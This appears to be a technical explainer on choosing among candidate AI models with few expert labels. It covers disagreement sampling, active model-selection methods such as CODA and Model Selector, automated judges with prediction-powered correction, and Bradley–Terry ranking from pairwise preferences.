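N = z² × ((d / gap)² − 1)

| Goal | A and B, random | A and B, disagreements | C and D, random | C and D, disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right pick 90% of the time | 57 | 5 | 215 | 70 |
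| Right pick 95% of the time | 95 | 7 | 354 | 115 |

The figures of 5 and 7 come from exact binomial probabilities, because the normal approximation is poor for so few labels. The saving is roughly the share of inputs on which the candidates agree. In a pool of 1,000 messages, A and B would disagree on about 90, and labelling all of those would show which is better on that pool with no sampling error.

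The labelled examples are still a random sample of the disagreements, so the mid-p test and the Beta distribution for small samples apply unchanged.

Balachandran (2026) proves in *Pay Only for Disagreement* that this is close to the best possible. Up to logarithmic factors, the minimum number of labels for a verdict with a stated error rate grows with the square of the disagreement rate if the auditor can see the disagreements, and in proportion to the rate otherwise. In replayed audits of model updates, the audits that needed labels used a median of 327, compared with 2,906 when labels were spread over all inputs. Both figures are higher than those in the table because each verdict had to meet a strict error limit throughout the audit.

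Sometimes the auditor needs no labels. The difference between two candidates' error rates can never exceed the rate at which they disagree, so if they disagree on less than 1 percent of inputs, an auditor who accepts one percentage point of regret can deploy either. Disagreement this low occurs mostly between two versions of one model, such as an original and its compressed copy. Balachandran approved 56 percent of harmless updates using only unlabelled inputs.

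### When both candidates are wrong in different ways

With more than two classes, the auditor may learn nothing about the gap from labelling a disagreement. If one candidate classifies a fox as a dog and the other classifies it as a cat, both are wrong and the score is 0. The auditor can't recognise such cases before labelling them.

How many labels this wastes depends on how often models make the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured this on multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models answering four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent for random guessing among the wrong options. Among 349 models on another set, where most questions had ten options, the figure was 42 percent.

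C and D are both wrong on 21 percent of examples. If they were multi-class models that gave the same wrong answer on 60 percent of those examples, they would disagree on about 41 percent of all examples instead of 33 percent, and the auditor would need 88 labels instead of 70 for a 90 percent chance of picking C. The auditor would need 96 labels if the models gave the same wrong answer on 42 percent of those examples, and 115 if they never did. Labelling randomly chosen examples would take 215.

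### Measures that depend on agreements

Disagreements settle which of two candidates has the lower error rate, but not which is better by every measure. When positives are rare, practitioners often prefer the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × true positives / (actual positives + predicted positives)

*When Disagreement Labels Do Not Identify F1 Rankings* (Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that can be applied to two message filters. Of ten messages, four are harmful. The first filter flags three messages that the second lets through, and only one of those is harmful. Both filters flag three others and let the last four through. The second filter makes one fewer error wherever the other three harmful messages are. But the first has the higher F1 score, 0.2 against 0, if those three are among the messages both let through, while the second has the higher score, 0.86 against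 0.80, if they are among those both flagged.

Labelling every disagreement in a batch of 500 items took 55 labels on average. With the best labelling order that Fernández-Barrios and colleagues tried, establishing with certainty which model had the best F1 took about 67 further labels, but guaranteeing a choice within 0.01 of the best F1 took only 20.

Inputs on which the candidates agree also matter when a system handles the cases in which it is confident and passes the rest to a person. A suitable measure then gives more weight to confident errors, so an error that two candidates share can count more against one than the other. Kuboyama (2026), in *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?*, compared sets of four or eight classifiers in 108 conditions. Labelling every input on which any two classifiers disagreed was enough to determine the most accurate classifier in every condition, but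 in no condition was it enough to determine the best one by the confidence-weighted measure. Determining that one required labelling at least 56 percent of the pool on average.

### Keeping track of which candidate is best

With many candidates, the auditor can still skip inputs on which they all agree. In Kuboyama's conditions, that left 21 percent of the pool on average. But labelling some of the remaining inputs only separates one weak candidate from another, which doesn't help to find the best.

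**Model Selector.** Okanovic, Kirsch and colleagues (2024), in *All models are wrong, some are useful*, avoid such examples by maintaining a probability that each candidate is the best. They assume that the best candidate errs on a share ε of inputs. All candidates start equal, and after some labels

P(candidate is best) ∝ (1 − ε)^(right answers) × ε^(wrong answers)

For every unlabelled input, the method treats each of the candidates' answers as the correct one and calculates how uncertain the probabilities would then be, measured by entropy. The expert labels the input with the lowest expected uncertainty. With two candidates and two classes, this means labelling inputs on which the candidates disagree. With more candidates, the method favours inputs on which those still in contention disagree. After the labelling, the auditor picks the candidate that answered the most labelled inputs correctly.

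Setting ε to the best candidate's error rate, the obvious choice, is risky when that rate is low. At 0.1, one label can change the relative odds of two candidates ninefold, so a few unlucky labels could rule out the best one. At 0.4, the factor is only 1.5. Okanovic and colleagues choose ε without labels. They derive provisional labels from the candidates' answers, usually by taking the most common answer, then try the method with several values of ε and keep the one that works best.

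Okanovic and colleagues compared Model Selector with five other methods on 18 collections of candidates, containing over 1,500 models in total. To find the best model in every run, Model Selector needed up to 94 percent fewer labels than the best of the other methods. To get within one point of the best model in every run, it needed a median of about 43 percent fewer labels, but on three collections it needed more. The largest increase, 24 percent, was on a dataset with a severe shift between the training data and the target pool. For that dataset, ε was automatically set to 0.5, a value at which labels leave the probabilities unchanged, so Model Selector was in effect sampling at random.

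**CODA** uses a *confusion matrix* for each candidate, a table of how often the candidate gives each answer to inputs of each true class. A single label can then change the estimates for many inputs. If a model calls a fox a dog, CODA lowers its estimated accuracy on foxes generally. The procedure in *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* has four steps:

1. Add up the candidates' predicted probabilities for each input and take the class with the highest total as its provisional label. Fill in the confusion matrices from these consensus labels, blended with a weak assumption that each candidate is right half the time in every class.
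2. Calculate each candidate's chance of being the best. Every entry in a matrix is uncertain, so a candidate's accuracy has a probability distribution with density fₖ, and Fₗ(a) is the probability that a rival's accuracy is below a:

 P(k is best) = ∫ fₖ(a) × ∏ Fₗ(a) da, with the product taken over all rivals l

3. For every unlabelled input, calculate how much its label would reduce the entropy H of these chances on average:

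 gain(x) = H(now) − Σ P(class c | x) × H(after label c)

4. Have the expert label the input with the largest gain, update the matrices and return to step 2.

**Select-LLM** extends the idea to written answers, which are rarely identical. Durmazkeser, Okanovic and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations*, replace agreement with a similarity s between two texts, such as the overlap of their words. The expert writes a reference answer to the chosen question, and each candidate's probability is multiplied by exp(s/τ), where s is the similarity of its answer to the reference and τ controls how strongly one answer counts. The next question is the one with the lowest value of

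Σⱼ Σₖ Pⱼ × Pₖ × s(answer j, answer k)

The sum is low when candidates that are each likely to be the best give dissimilar answers. One reference answer is enough to score every candidate.

On each of 23 datasets, with 156 models in total, Select-LLM needed fewer reference answers than the strongest competing method to find the best model in every run. The reduction ranged from 15 percent on translation from Russian to 82 percent on news summaries. These results cover only tasks where similarity to a reference is an acceptable measure of quality, which excludes judging human preferences or harmfulness, since a good answer may then look nothing like the reference.

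### The CODA benchmark

The test of CODA is the broadest comparison of these methods for classifiers, with 26 tasks and more than 3,500 models. Twelve tasks move between photographs, paintings, clip art and sketches, four come from a collection of real-world shifts, and the other ten are standard image and text tasks. CODA found a model within one point of the best with fewer than 25 labels more than half the time, and with fewer than 100 more than 80 percent of the time.

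The main measure was *cumulative regret*, the sum of the regrets of the models a method would have picked after each of the first 100 labels. Dividing by 100 gives the average regret of those picks. The table summarises it over the 26 tasks, in percentage points.

| Method | Median | Mean | Tasks on which it was best |
|---|---|---|---|
| CODA | 0.7 | 1.9 | 18 |
| Model Selector | 1.8 | 2.0 | 3 |
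| Active testing | 2.2 | 2.2 | 1 |
| Uncertainty sampling | 2.2 | 2.7 | 3 |
| Random sampling | 2.3 | 2.4 | 0 |
| Variance minimisation | 2.7 | 2.7 | 1 |

Active testing, adapted to sample for all the candidates at once, was barely better than random sampling, with lower regret on 16 of the 26 tasks. The weights that keep its estimates unbiased also make them noisy when there are few labels.

Variance minimisation, which draws examples to reduce the variance of the differences between candidates, did slightly worse than random sampling. It is similar to the rule of Sawade and colleagues, which is optimal for large samples and two candidates. Here most tasks had between 80 and 240 candidates, and the method covered every pair, including pairs of models with no chance of winning.

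Uncertainty sampling labels the inputs on which the candidates' combined prediction is least certain. It worked very well on some tasks and very poorly on others, with average regret ranging from 0.07 to 9.2 points.

CODA's mean is much higher than its median because of one very poor result, on a grammar task called CoLA. Without that task, the mean would be 1.1 points. Random sampling also did fairly well by the hundredth label, with an average regret of 1.2 points across the tasks. The better methods therefore help most when the budget is a few dozen labels, or when one point of accuracy matters.

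### Four real-world shifts

The tasks from the collection of real-world shifts most closely resemble an auditor's situation. The first column of figures shows the regret from choosing a model by its accuracy on the old validation data, with no new labels. All figures are in percentage points.

| Task | Old labels only | Random, average | Active testing, average | CODA, average | Random, after 100 labels | CODA, after 100 labels |
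|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 9.8 | 2.9 | 3.9 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| FMoW | 0.8 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| Camelyon17 | 4.3 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 2.9 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| CivilComments | – | 1.4 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 0.7 | 2.8 |

On iWildCam, 48 candidate models sort wildlife photographs into 182 classes. Choosing by the old labels gives a model almost ten points worse than the best. After 50 new labels, CODA's choice was within one point of the best, while random sampling's was 2.1 points worse than the best and active testing's was 4.5 points worse.

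FMoW has 240 candidate models that identify land use in satellite images. The model that did best on the old data was only 0.8 points below the best candidate, while models chosen using 100 random labels were 1.4 points below it on average. Discarding the old ranking in favour of a small random sample would therefore have been worse than collecting no labels. CODA did better than both approaches.

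The 40 candidates for Camelyon17 detect tumours in tissue slides. CODA's first pick, based only on consensus among the candidates, was 11.3 points below the best candidate and much worse than the one chosen using the old labels. After 50 labels, CODA's pick was 0.6 points below the best, about the same as with random sampling, so CODA saved no labels.

On CivilComments, where 20 candidates detect toxic comments, the model CODA chose was still 2.8 points below the best after 100 labels. Uncertainty sampling had found the best model by the 50th label. But on Camelyon17, uncertainty sampling was still more than three points below the best after 100 labels, so switching to it for all two-class tasks would not be safe.

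The failure on CivilComments has two causes, according to *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection*. Toxic comments are much rarer than harmless ones, and the best candidate is 98 percent accurate on harmless comments but only 54 percent accurate on toxic ones. CODA calculates overall accuracy by weighting the classes by their estimated shares, and early on it overestimates the share of the rare class. If 10 percent of comments were toxic, the best candidate would be right on 93.6 percent of all comments and would beat a rival that is right on 90 percent of each class. But if CODA estimated the toxic share at 30 percent, it would put the best candidate's accuracy at 84.8 percent and rank the rival higher.

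On CoLA, where 109 candidates judge whether sentences are grammatical, the same combination had the opposite effect. CODA's pick after 50 labels was only 0.4 points below the best. Around the seventieth label it switched to a model that gives the same answer to every sentence, again because it overestimated how balanced the classes are. After 100 labels its regret was 56 points. Imbalance alone doesn't explain this, since the classes in iWildCam are also very unequal and CODA did well there. But like these two tasks, a filter for harmful requests has two classes, one of them rare, and candidates that may favour one answer. An auditor could guard against the worst outcome by checking the chosen model on about twenty random examples, which would almost certainly have exposed the bad pick on CoLA.

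### When the candidates share an error

Consensus is a good starting point only if the candidates tend to make different mistakes. Suppose an auditor adds two lightly modified copies of B to the comparison of A and B. Whenever A disagrees with B, the copies give the same answer as B, so the majority is three to one against A. Measured against the consensus, A's error rate is 9 percent and B's is about zero, but their true error rates are 10 and 15 percent. CODA would initially rank the worse model higher, and the labels would have to correct that. Model Selector is less affected because all its candidates start equal, but it uses the consensus to choose ε.

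Models can make the same errors even when they don't look like copies of each other. Kim and colleagues found two language models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, that gave the same answer on 99.9 percent of the questions both got wrong. Models from the same company shared more errors on average, and so did more accurate models, even after the analysis controlled for company and architecture. A majority vote therefore adds least when the shortlisted models are all strong.

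In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of questions, but often only a minority were. A method that scored the models by their agreement with the majority would have penalised the best one for many of its correct answers.

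Shared errors have a milder effect on plain disagreement sampling. They mean fewer labels are wasted on inputs that both candidates get wrong, and the choice between the two depends only on the expert's labels. For methods that do rely on consensus, dropping near-duplicate candidates before the audit is a simple precaution.

### What low regret leaves open

Cumulative regret differs from the misselection probability. When the candidates included models adapted from photographs to sketches, CODA picked the wrong model in all five runs, after both 50 and 100 labels, but its pick was only one point below the best each time. Across all 26 tasks, its pick after 100 labels was within about a point of the best on 22, but was the best, to within rounding, on only seven. Such picks are good enough for an auditor who can accept a model one point below the best, but it would be misleading to report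 them as the best models.

Conversely, a method that usually finds the best model can occasionally choose a much worse one. Durmazkeser and colleagues tested Select-LLM on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using the number of labelled questions at which it finds the best model 70 percent of the time. In the worst 5 percent of runs, the chosen model scored at least 14.4 percent below the best. With the same number of randomly chosen questions, that figure was 2.4 percent. Select-LLM had smaller losses than random selection on most datasets, but the auditor can't tell in advance whether the target pool will resemble those datasets or GSM8K.

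Repeating a test five times is also less informative about CODA than about random sampling. CODA is deterministic once the pool and the candidates are fixed, so its five runs were identical on most tasks. Its reliability has to be judged across tasks, and two clear failures in 26 tasks are too few to estimate how often it would clearly fail in new deployments.

None of the three methods for many candidates provides a limit on its error rate. CODA gives a probability that its current pick is the best, but that probability depends on the estimated class shares, which were wrong on CoLA, and the benchmark evaluated CODA's picks, not the accuracy of its probabilities. The CoLA result also shows that more labelling can make the choice much worse. Durmazkeser and colleagues list stopping rules and theoretical guarantees as future work. Sawade and colleagues provide a p-value, but it is valid only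 for large samples and a budget fixed in advance.

An auditor can combine the two approaches by using CODA or Model Selector to find two finalists, then labelling a fresh random sample of the inputs on which the finalists disagree. If the finalists were C and D, 70 fresh labels would give a 90 percent chance of picking C. That figure covers only the final choice, and the risk that the first stage discarded the best model is unknown.

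## Automated judges as a supplement to human labels

A language model can act as an automated judge that assesses whether a candidate's output is right or safe. Its verdicts serve as proxy labels and are inexpensive enough to collect for the whole target pool. However large the pool is, the average verdict still includes the judge's mistakes, so the auditor needs some audit labels to correct that average.

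### The prediction-powered estimate

*Prediction-powered inference* averages the proxy losses over the whole pool, then adds the judge's average error on the audited examples:

R̂ = R̃ + (1/n) Σ (ℓᵢ − ℓ̃ᵢ)

Here R̃ is the average proxy loss over the pool, n is the number of audited examples, and ℓᵢ and ℓ̃ᵢ are the losses assigned by the expert and the judge to example i. Suppose a judge marks 12 percent of a chatbot's 10,000 replies as failures. An expert checks 100 random replies and finds 15 failures, while the judge marked 11 of the same 100. The judge's failure rate is 4 percentage points too low on this sample, so the corrected estimate is 12 + 4 = 16 percent.

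With a poor judge, this correction can be noisier than the plain average of the audit labels. The remedy is to scale the correction by a factor λ, as in prediction-powered active testing:

R̂ = (1/n) Σ ℓᵢ − λ × [(1/n) Σ ℓ̃ᵢ − R̃]

Setting λ to 1 gives the first formula. If the pool is so large that R̃ has almost no noise, the variance is

(1/n) × (σ² − 2λρσσ̃ + λ²σ̃²)

where σ and σ̃ are the standard deviations of the true and proxy losses and ρ is the correlation between them. The variance is smallest at λ = ρσ/σ̃, where it equals

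(σ²/n) × (1 − ρ²)

Without the judge it would be σ²/n, so the judge multiplies the number of labels needed by 1 − ρ².

| Correlation ρ | 1 − ρ² | Labels saved | What 100 audit labels are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 25% | 133 |
| 0.7 | 0.51 | 49% | 196 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 81% | 526 |

The saving is smaller when the pool of examples with only a proxy label is small. With N such examples and n audit labels, the factor is 1 − ρ² × N/(N + n). If N is 900 and n is 100, a correlation (ρ) of 0.9 saves 73 percent of the labels, compared with 81 percent for an unlimited pool. The auditor also has to estimate the best λ from the audited examples, which adds some error when there are only a few dozen.

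### The factor-of-two limit

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if a judge agrees with the expert at least half the time, but no more often than the model it judges is right, then ρ² is at most 0.5, so the judge can save at most half of the labels. They also proved that no other unbiased estimate built from the same labels has a lower variance than the prediction-powered one.

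The limit exists because a good model rarely fails, and a judge that makes as many mistakes as the model can't identify those few failures. Classifier A from the message example is right on 90 percent of target messages. Suppose the judge is also right on 90 percent and scores A by whether their answers match. The number of human labels the judge saves then depends on how many of A's errors it shares.

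| Share of A's errors that the judge also makes | ρ² | Labels saved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 44% |
| A tenth, as with independent errors | 0.39 | 39% |
| Half | 0.20 | 20% |
| All | 0 | None |

The judge and the expert agree on 90 percent of A's scores in every row, even the last, where the judge approves everything A does. A high agreement rate is therefore no evidence that a judge will reduce the number of human labels needed.

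The proof assumes that the expert and the judge both give right-or-wrong scores, and that the audit labels cover a random sample. It also assumes that the auditor can learn the judge's error rates only from those labels. For judges that give probabilities instead of verdicts, Dorner and colleagues proved a similar limit, but only for the prediction-powered estimate.

A stronger judge can save more labels. If it makes a fraction ε as many mistakes as the model, the audit labels can replace up to 2/ε times as many labels used without a judge. A judge that makes half as many mistakes could save up to 75 percent of the labels. On a classification task, such a judge would itself be a good candidate for deployment unless it were too slow or expensive. The case for judges is stronger on tasks where checking an answer is much easier than producing one.

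Dorner and colleagues measured the factor by which a judge could reduce the number of human labels needed on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and on MT-Bench, where experts compare chatbots' answers. The factor stayed below two on both, except when leading models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B. On MMLU it was often well below two, even when the judge was somewhat better than the model it judged. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts raised the factor, to slightly above two for one model that was 5 percent less accurate than the judge.

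An automated judge saves the fewest human labels when the new model is right wherever the judge is right and also on some inputs where the judge is wrong. The two then disagree only where the model is right and the judge is wrong, and using the judge can reduce the number of human labels needed by at most 11 percent.

### How a good judge can reverse a ranking

A judge's mistakes don't change a ranking if they raise or lower every candidate's score by the same amount, but they can reverse it if they favour one candidate. Suppose classifiers C and D, which check whether replies follow company policy, are right on 65 and 60 percent of examples. If a judge labels the same examples and is right on 90 percent of them, its labels could still put D ahead of C if enough of its mistakes favour D.

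| Who is right | Share of examples | Share on which the judge is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 46% | 3% |
| Only C | 19% | 4% |
| Only D | 14% | 1% |
| Neither | 21% | 2% |

With two classes, each mistake by the judge marks a correct answer wrong or a wrong answer correct. C loses 7 points and gains 3, so its measured accuracy falls from 65 to 61 percent. D loses 4 and gains 6, so its measured accuracy rises from 60 to 62 percent. The judge therefore ranks D first, even though it agrees with the expert on 90 percent of the scores for each classifier. A larger pool would make this wrong ranking look more certain.

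The error in the gap is the difference between the judge's two biases, here −4 for C and +2 for D. For a candidate that fails on a share p of inputs, the bias in its judged failure rate is

α(1 − p) − βp

where α is the share of good outputs that the judge wrongly flags and β is the share of failures that it misses. If α and β are the same for both candidates, the judged gap is the true gap times 1 − α − β. It shrinks but keeps its sign as long as the judge does better than chance. A judge that was wrong on a random 10 percent of examples would put C ahead of D by 4 points instead of 5.

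An agreement rate alone doesn't show whether a judge's errors will distort the ranking of candidates. At 90 percent agreement, a candidate's judged score can be up to 10 points too high or too low, so only a gap of more than 20 points between two candidates guarantees their order. Yet when Dorner and colleagues simulated a judge that gave random wrong answers 40 percent of the time, it ranked models on MMLU almost perfectly. Llama-3-70B, a real judge with 79 percent accuracy, ranked the ten leading models badly out of order.

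Ranking candidates by their agreement with a judge can even reverse their true order. Suppose a judge is right on 80 percent of two-class inputs, and two candidates are right on all of those and on some others, for totals of 85 and 90 percent. The weaker candidate shares the judge's error on 15 percent of inputs, so it agrees with the judge on 95 percent. The stronger one shares the judge's error on only 10 percent and agrees on 90 percent, so it ranks lower.

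Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, found this kind of distortion in a comparison of prompts. Six models answered questions about invented films, cities and scientists, and an automated scorer checked whether they made unsupported claims. The scorer did well overall on a balanced sample of 288 responses, with an F1 score of 0.916, but it wrongly flagged 2.6 to 33.3 percent of acceptable responses, depending on the prompt. Each prompt had only 48 responses, so chance could explain that spread.

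Stronger evidence comes from 300 matched cases. The scorer's labels showed models making unsupported claims 9.3 points more often after a user sounded certain than after a neutral follow-up. The audit labels put the difference at 2.3 points, with an interval that included zero. Two other comparisons kept their direction, and none reversed. However, the audit labels came from another language model, not from people, so the study shows that two automated scorers can give different results for the same comparison, but not which result is right. It also compared prompts rather than candidate models, though the arithmetic is the same for both.

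Correcting for a judge's known preferences can make its judgements less useful. Judges tend to favour long answers, but people may favour them too, sometimes with good reason. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports that correcting for length made it harder to find the best summaries in a collection where human scores also rose with length. The correction helped on another test, where the human labels did not reflect the judge's preference.

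### Correcting the gap itself

Prediction-powered inference works for rankings if the auditor applies it to the difference between two candidates. For each audited example, the auditor compares the true difference in loss with the judged difference, then uses the average error to correct the judged gap over the pool. This makes the judge in the example of C and D useful even though it ranks D above C. Its judged differences correlate at 0.70 with the true ones, so the auditor needs about 109 random labels instead of 215 for a 90 percent chance of picking C.

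That is still more than the 70 labels needed when the expert only labels examples on which C and D disagree. Combining the two methods, by correcting the judge on a random sample of disagreements, reduces the number to about 35. This assumes a pool with many disagreements and a good value of λ.

The best λ for estimating the gap between two candidates differs from the best λ for estimating either candidate's score. Dorner and colleagues warn that choosing a separate λ for each pair can produce a circular ranking, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Using the same λ for every pair avoids this but loses some precision.

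Crayton's study shows why it matters to audit the examples being compared. An attempt to correct one comparison with error rates from the separate sample of 288 responses changed the difference from 11.3 to 3.2 points, while direct labelling gave 7.0. The interval for the corrected difference ran from −14.6 to 19.7 points, too wide to determine even its sign.

### Choosing which verdicts to check

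Audit labels are most useful where the judge's verdict leaves the expert's answer uncertain. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, estimate that uncertainty from earlier audits and the outputs of several judges. Their method, AAELI, makes each item's chance of an audit proportional to the estimated standard deviation of its human label. An item with a 50 percent chance of being a failure is about five times as likely to be audited as one with a 1 percent chance. As in active testing, weights keep the estimate valid even if the judges are poor.

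In one test, AAELI estimated how often a language model's preferences matched people's on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two chatbots' answers. It needed about 870 human labels for an interval 10 points wide, against 1,100 for the best competing method. The interval remains valid even if the auditor checks it after every label, which partly explains why the label counts are so high. AAELI estimates a single average, and Gao and colleagues leave ranking several models to future work.

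In simulations, auditing the items on which the automated judges disagreed was much worse than auditing at random. This is consistent with the savings from labelling inputs on which the candidate models disagree, because judges can disagree on items that people find easy and agree on items that people disagree about.

*AURA* (Zhang, Hung and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability that a person would agree with each pairwise verdict. It sends uncertain cases to people and applies what it learns to similar comparisons. The system aims to correct individual verdicts, but an auditor who wants an unbiased win rate from the reviewed cases also has to know each case's probability of being reviewed.

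### Assuming limits on the judge's errors

The factor-of-two limit applies to an auditor who has to learn the judge's error rates from scratch. If those rates were known exactly, the variance would be that of the audit labels alone multiplied by

1 / (1 + ρ² × N/n)

and would keep falling as the pool grew. With 100 audit labels, 900 further proxy labels and ρ² = 0.5, the factor is 0.18, compared with 0.55 when the rates are unknown.

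*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the model's failure rate and the judge's error rates together, but restricts the error rates to a plausible range calculated from the audit labels. This restriction introduces a little bias but reduces noise. In tests on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot replies, squared error was up to about 9 percent lower than with existing methods, and up to about 30 percent lower when the method treated cases separately according to the judge's confidence. The gains were largest with few labels.

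Wrong limits on the judge's error rates cause a bias that more data won't remove, and the limits can be wrong in opposite directions for different models. Suppose two chatbots fail on 10 and 15 percent of requests, and the judge catches 90 percent of failures. The auditor assumes the judge wrongly flags 5 percent of good replies, but the true figures are 8 percent for the first chatbot and 2 percent for the second. The corrected failure rates are then 13.2 and 12.0 percent, so the worse chatbot ranks first. Shen and colleagues tested their method on one model's failure rate at a time, so its effect on rankings is unknown.

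### When the answer key is uncertain

All these corrections assume the expert is right, but experts make mistakes and sometimes revise their rules. In *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change*, Lu, Zhu and Li (2026) kept models' predictions fixed and changed only how they were scored. They preregistered the plan, but the counts of ranking reversals were exploratory. The main task was relation extraction, finding the facts a document states about people, places and other entities.

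The order of two models reversed in 13 of 57 checks. Ten of these reversals came from switching between a fixed cut-off and each model's own, where the cut-off is the score above which a model's output counts as a prediction. The other three came from a new answer key, and none came from a different scoring formula. In translation, however, replacing one common scoring formula with another reversed the order of 10 of 120 pairs of models.

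The revised key mainly added true facts that the original annotators had missed. Under the old key, models lost points for finding those facts, so the key's errors penalised thorough models most, and these errors don't average out as the test set grows.

Re-annotating TACRED, another relation-extraction test, changed the order of 88 of the 990 pairs formed by 45 systems. In 40 of those 88 pairs, the two systems scored within half a point of each other. Lu and colleagues prove that a pair can't reverse if the gap between the two models' scores is larger than the sum of their changes in score, so a clear lead is fairly unlikely to reverse.

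Changing the answer key affects the gap between C and D in the same way as a judge's mistake. Each changed answer on which they disagree moves the gap by two examples, so C loses its 5-point lead if the changes that favour D outnumber those that favour C by 2.5 percent of all examples. With a one-point lead, 0.5 percent would be enough.

Random mistakes by the expert mainly increase the number of labels needed. If 5 percent of audit labels were wrong at random, the apparent gap would shrink to 4.5 points, and a 90 percent chance of picking C would take about 87 labelled disagreements instead of 70. Consistent mistakes are more dangerous because the same expert would repeat them in any extra labels. A second expert can help find them, and the most useful examples to recheck are those on which the leading candidates disagree.

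## Paired-comparison models for ranking from preferences

An expert often can't write the one right answer to a request for advice, but can say which of two answers is better. The audit label is then a preference between two candidates' outputs for the same prompt. With only two candidates, the auditor can score each comparison +1 or −1 and use the formulas for paired examples. If one candidate wins 55 percent of the comparisons, the average score is 0.1 and the variance is 0.99, so the auditor needs about 268 comparisons to have a 95 percent chance of picking the better candidate.

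With eight candidates, a budget of 280 comparisons allows only ten for each of the 28 pairs. A paired-comparison model combines the results from all pairs into one score per candidate.

### The Bradley–Terry model

The most common model dates from 1952 and bears the names of Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. It gives each candidate i a score θᵢ and assumes that the chance of winning depends only on the difference between two scores:

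P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θᵢ − θⱼ)))

Equal scores give each candidate a 50 percent chance. Elo points, familiar from chess, express the same difference on another scale:

difference in points = 400 × log₁₀(win rate / loss rate)

A 55 percent win rate corresponds to a score difference of 400 × log₁₀(0.55/0.45), or about 35 points. Predicted win rates depend only on score differences, so one candidate's score can be set to any value. Chatbot Arena, for example, fixes one reference model at 1,114 points.

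Differences between current chatbots can be small on this scale. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), in which people chose between answers to marketing briefs, found scores from −0.27 to 0.18. That gap is equivalent to 78 points, so the top model would beat the bottom one in only 61 percent of comparisons. Telling even those two apart with 95 percent reliability would take about 53 direct comparisons.

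The best-fitting scores are those that make the observed results most probable. They maximise the log-likelihood

Σ wᵢⱼ × log P(i beats j)

where wᵢⱼ is the number of times i beat j and the sum includes both orders of every pair. At the maximum, each candidate's actual number of wins equals the number the model expects. A simple way to get there is to write sᵢ for exp(θᵢ), start with every s at 1 and repeat

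sᵢ ← (total wins of i) / Σ [nᵢⱼ / (sᵢ + sⱼ)]

until the values settle, where nᵢⱼ is the number of comparisons between i and j. If a candidate has won every comparison, its score grows without limit. This happens easily with a few dozen labels, and adding an imaginary win and loss for each candidate prevents it.

Suppose that an auditor has compared three chatbots, X, Y and Z, but has only 20 comparisons between X and Y.

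| Pair | Comparisons | Wins for the first | Observed win rate | Fitted win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X against Y | 20 | 10 | 50% | 58% |
| X against Z | 100 | 70 | 70% | 68% |
| Y against Z | 100 | 60 | 60% | 62% |

X and Y tied in their direct comparison, but X did better than Y against their common opponent, Z. The paired-comparison model puts X 135 points above Z and Y 82 points above Z, so X leads Y by 53 points, with about an 89 percent chance that X is better.

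The 200 comparisons with Z are about as informative as 45 direct comparisons between X and Y. Matching one direct judgment takes roughly four indirect ones, because the auditor has to estimate two win rates, each from half of the judgments. Indirect evidence is useful when the judgments already exist or also help rank Z. An auditor who has narrowed the choice to X and Y should compare them directly.

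### Whether the model saves comparisons

The formula adds an assumption, and one might expect it to save many labels in return. Heckel, Shah and colleagues (2016), in *Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help*, proved that it saves little when outcomes are noisy. They compared it with an algorithm that only counts wins. To find the best of n candidates, the algorithm works in rounds:

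1. Compare every remaining candidate with an opponent drawn at random from all the others, and update its share of wins.
2. Drop any candidate whose share is more than 4α below the leader's, where α = √(log(125n × log(1.12t)/δ) / t), t is the number of rounds so far and δ is the permitted misselection probability.
3. Stop when only one candidate remains.

Write τᵢ for candidate i's chance of beating a random opponent, with the candidates numbered from best to worst. Apart from constants and logarithms, the number of comparisons is

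1/(τ₁ − τ₂)² + Σ 1/(τ₁ − τᵢ)², with the sum over all candidates but the best

Weak candidates drop out after few comparisons. If ten candidates have win shares spaced five percentage points apart, the formula gives about 1,000 comparisons. For a method that compares pairs at random throughout, the figure is n/(τ₁ − τ₂)², or 4,000.

Heckel and colleagues then showed that an algorithm can't do much better even if it uses the Bradley–Terry formula and the formula holds exactly. The minimum number of comparisons it needs contains the same sum, so using the formula can reduce the count by at most a logarithmic factor. The proof requires win rates that aren't close to 0 or 100 percent, which is usually the case between good chatbots. When the better candidate nearly always wins, ranking is much like sorting a list, and a method built on the formula can skip most pairs.

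The result describes how the number of comparisons grows, but constant factors can matter a great deal to someone with 200 labels. With its stated constants, the algorithm would need roughly 35,000 comparisons to separate two chatbots at a 5 percent error rate when one is preferred 55 percent of the time. Heckel and colleagues call these constants very conservative and used smaller ones in their simulations.

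When labels are few, a paired-comparison model helps mainly by correcting for differences in the strength of each candidate's opponents. A chatbot compared mostly with weak opponents has an inflated win rate, and the model adjusts for this. Choosing opponents at random evens out these differences over many comparisons, but not within the first few dozen.

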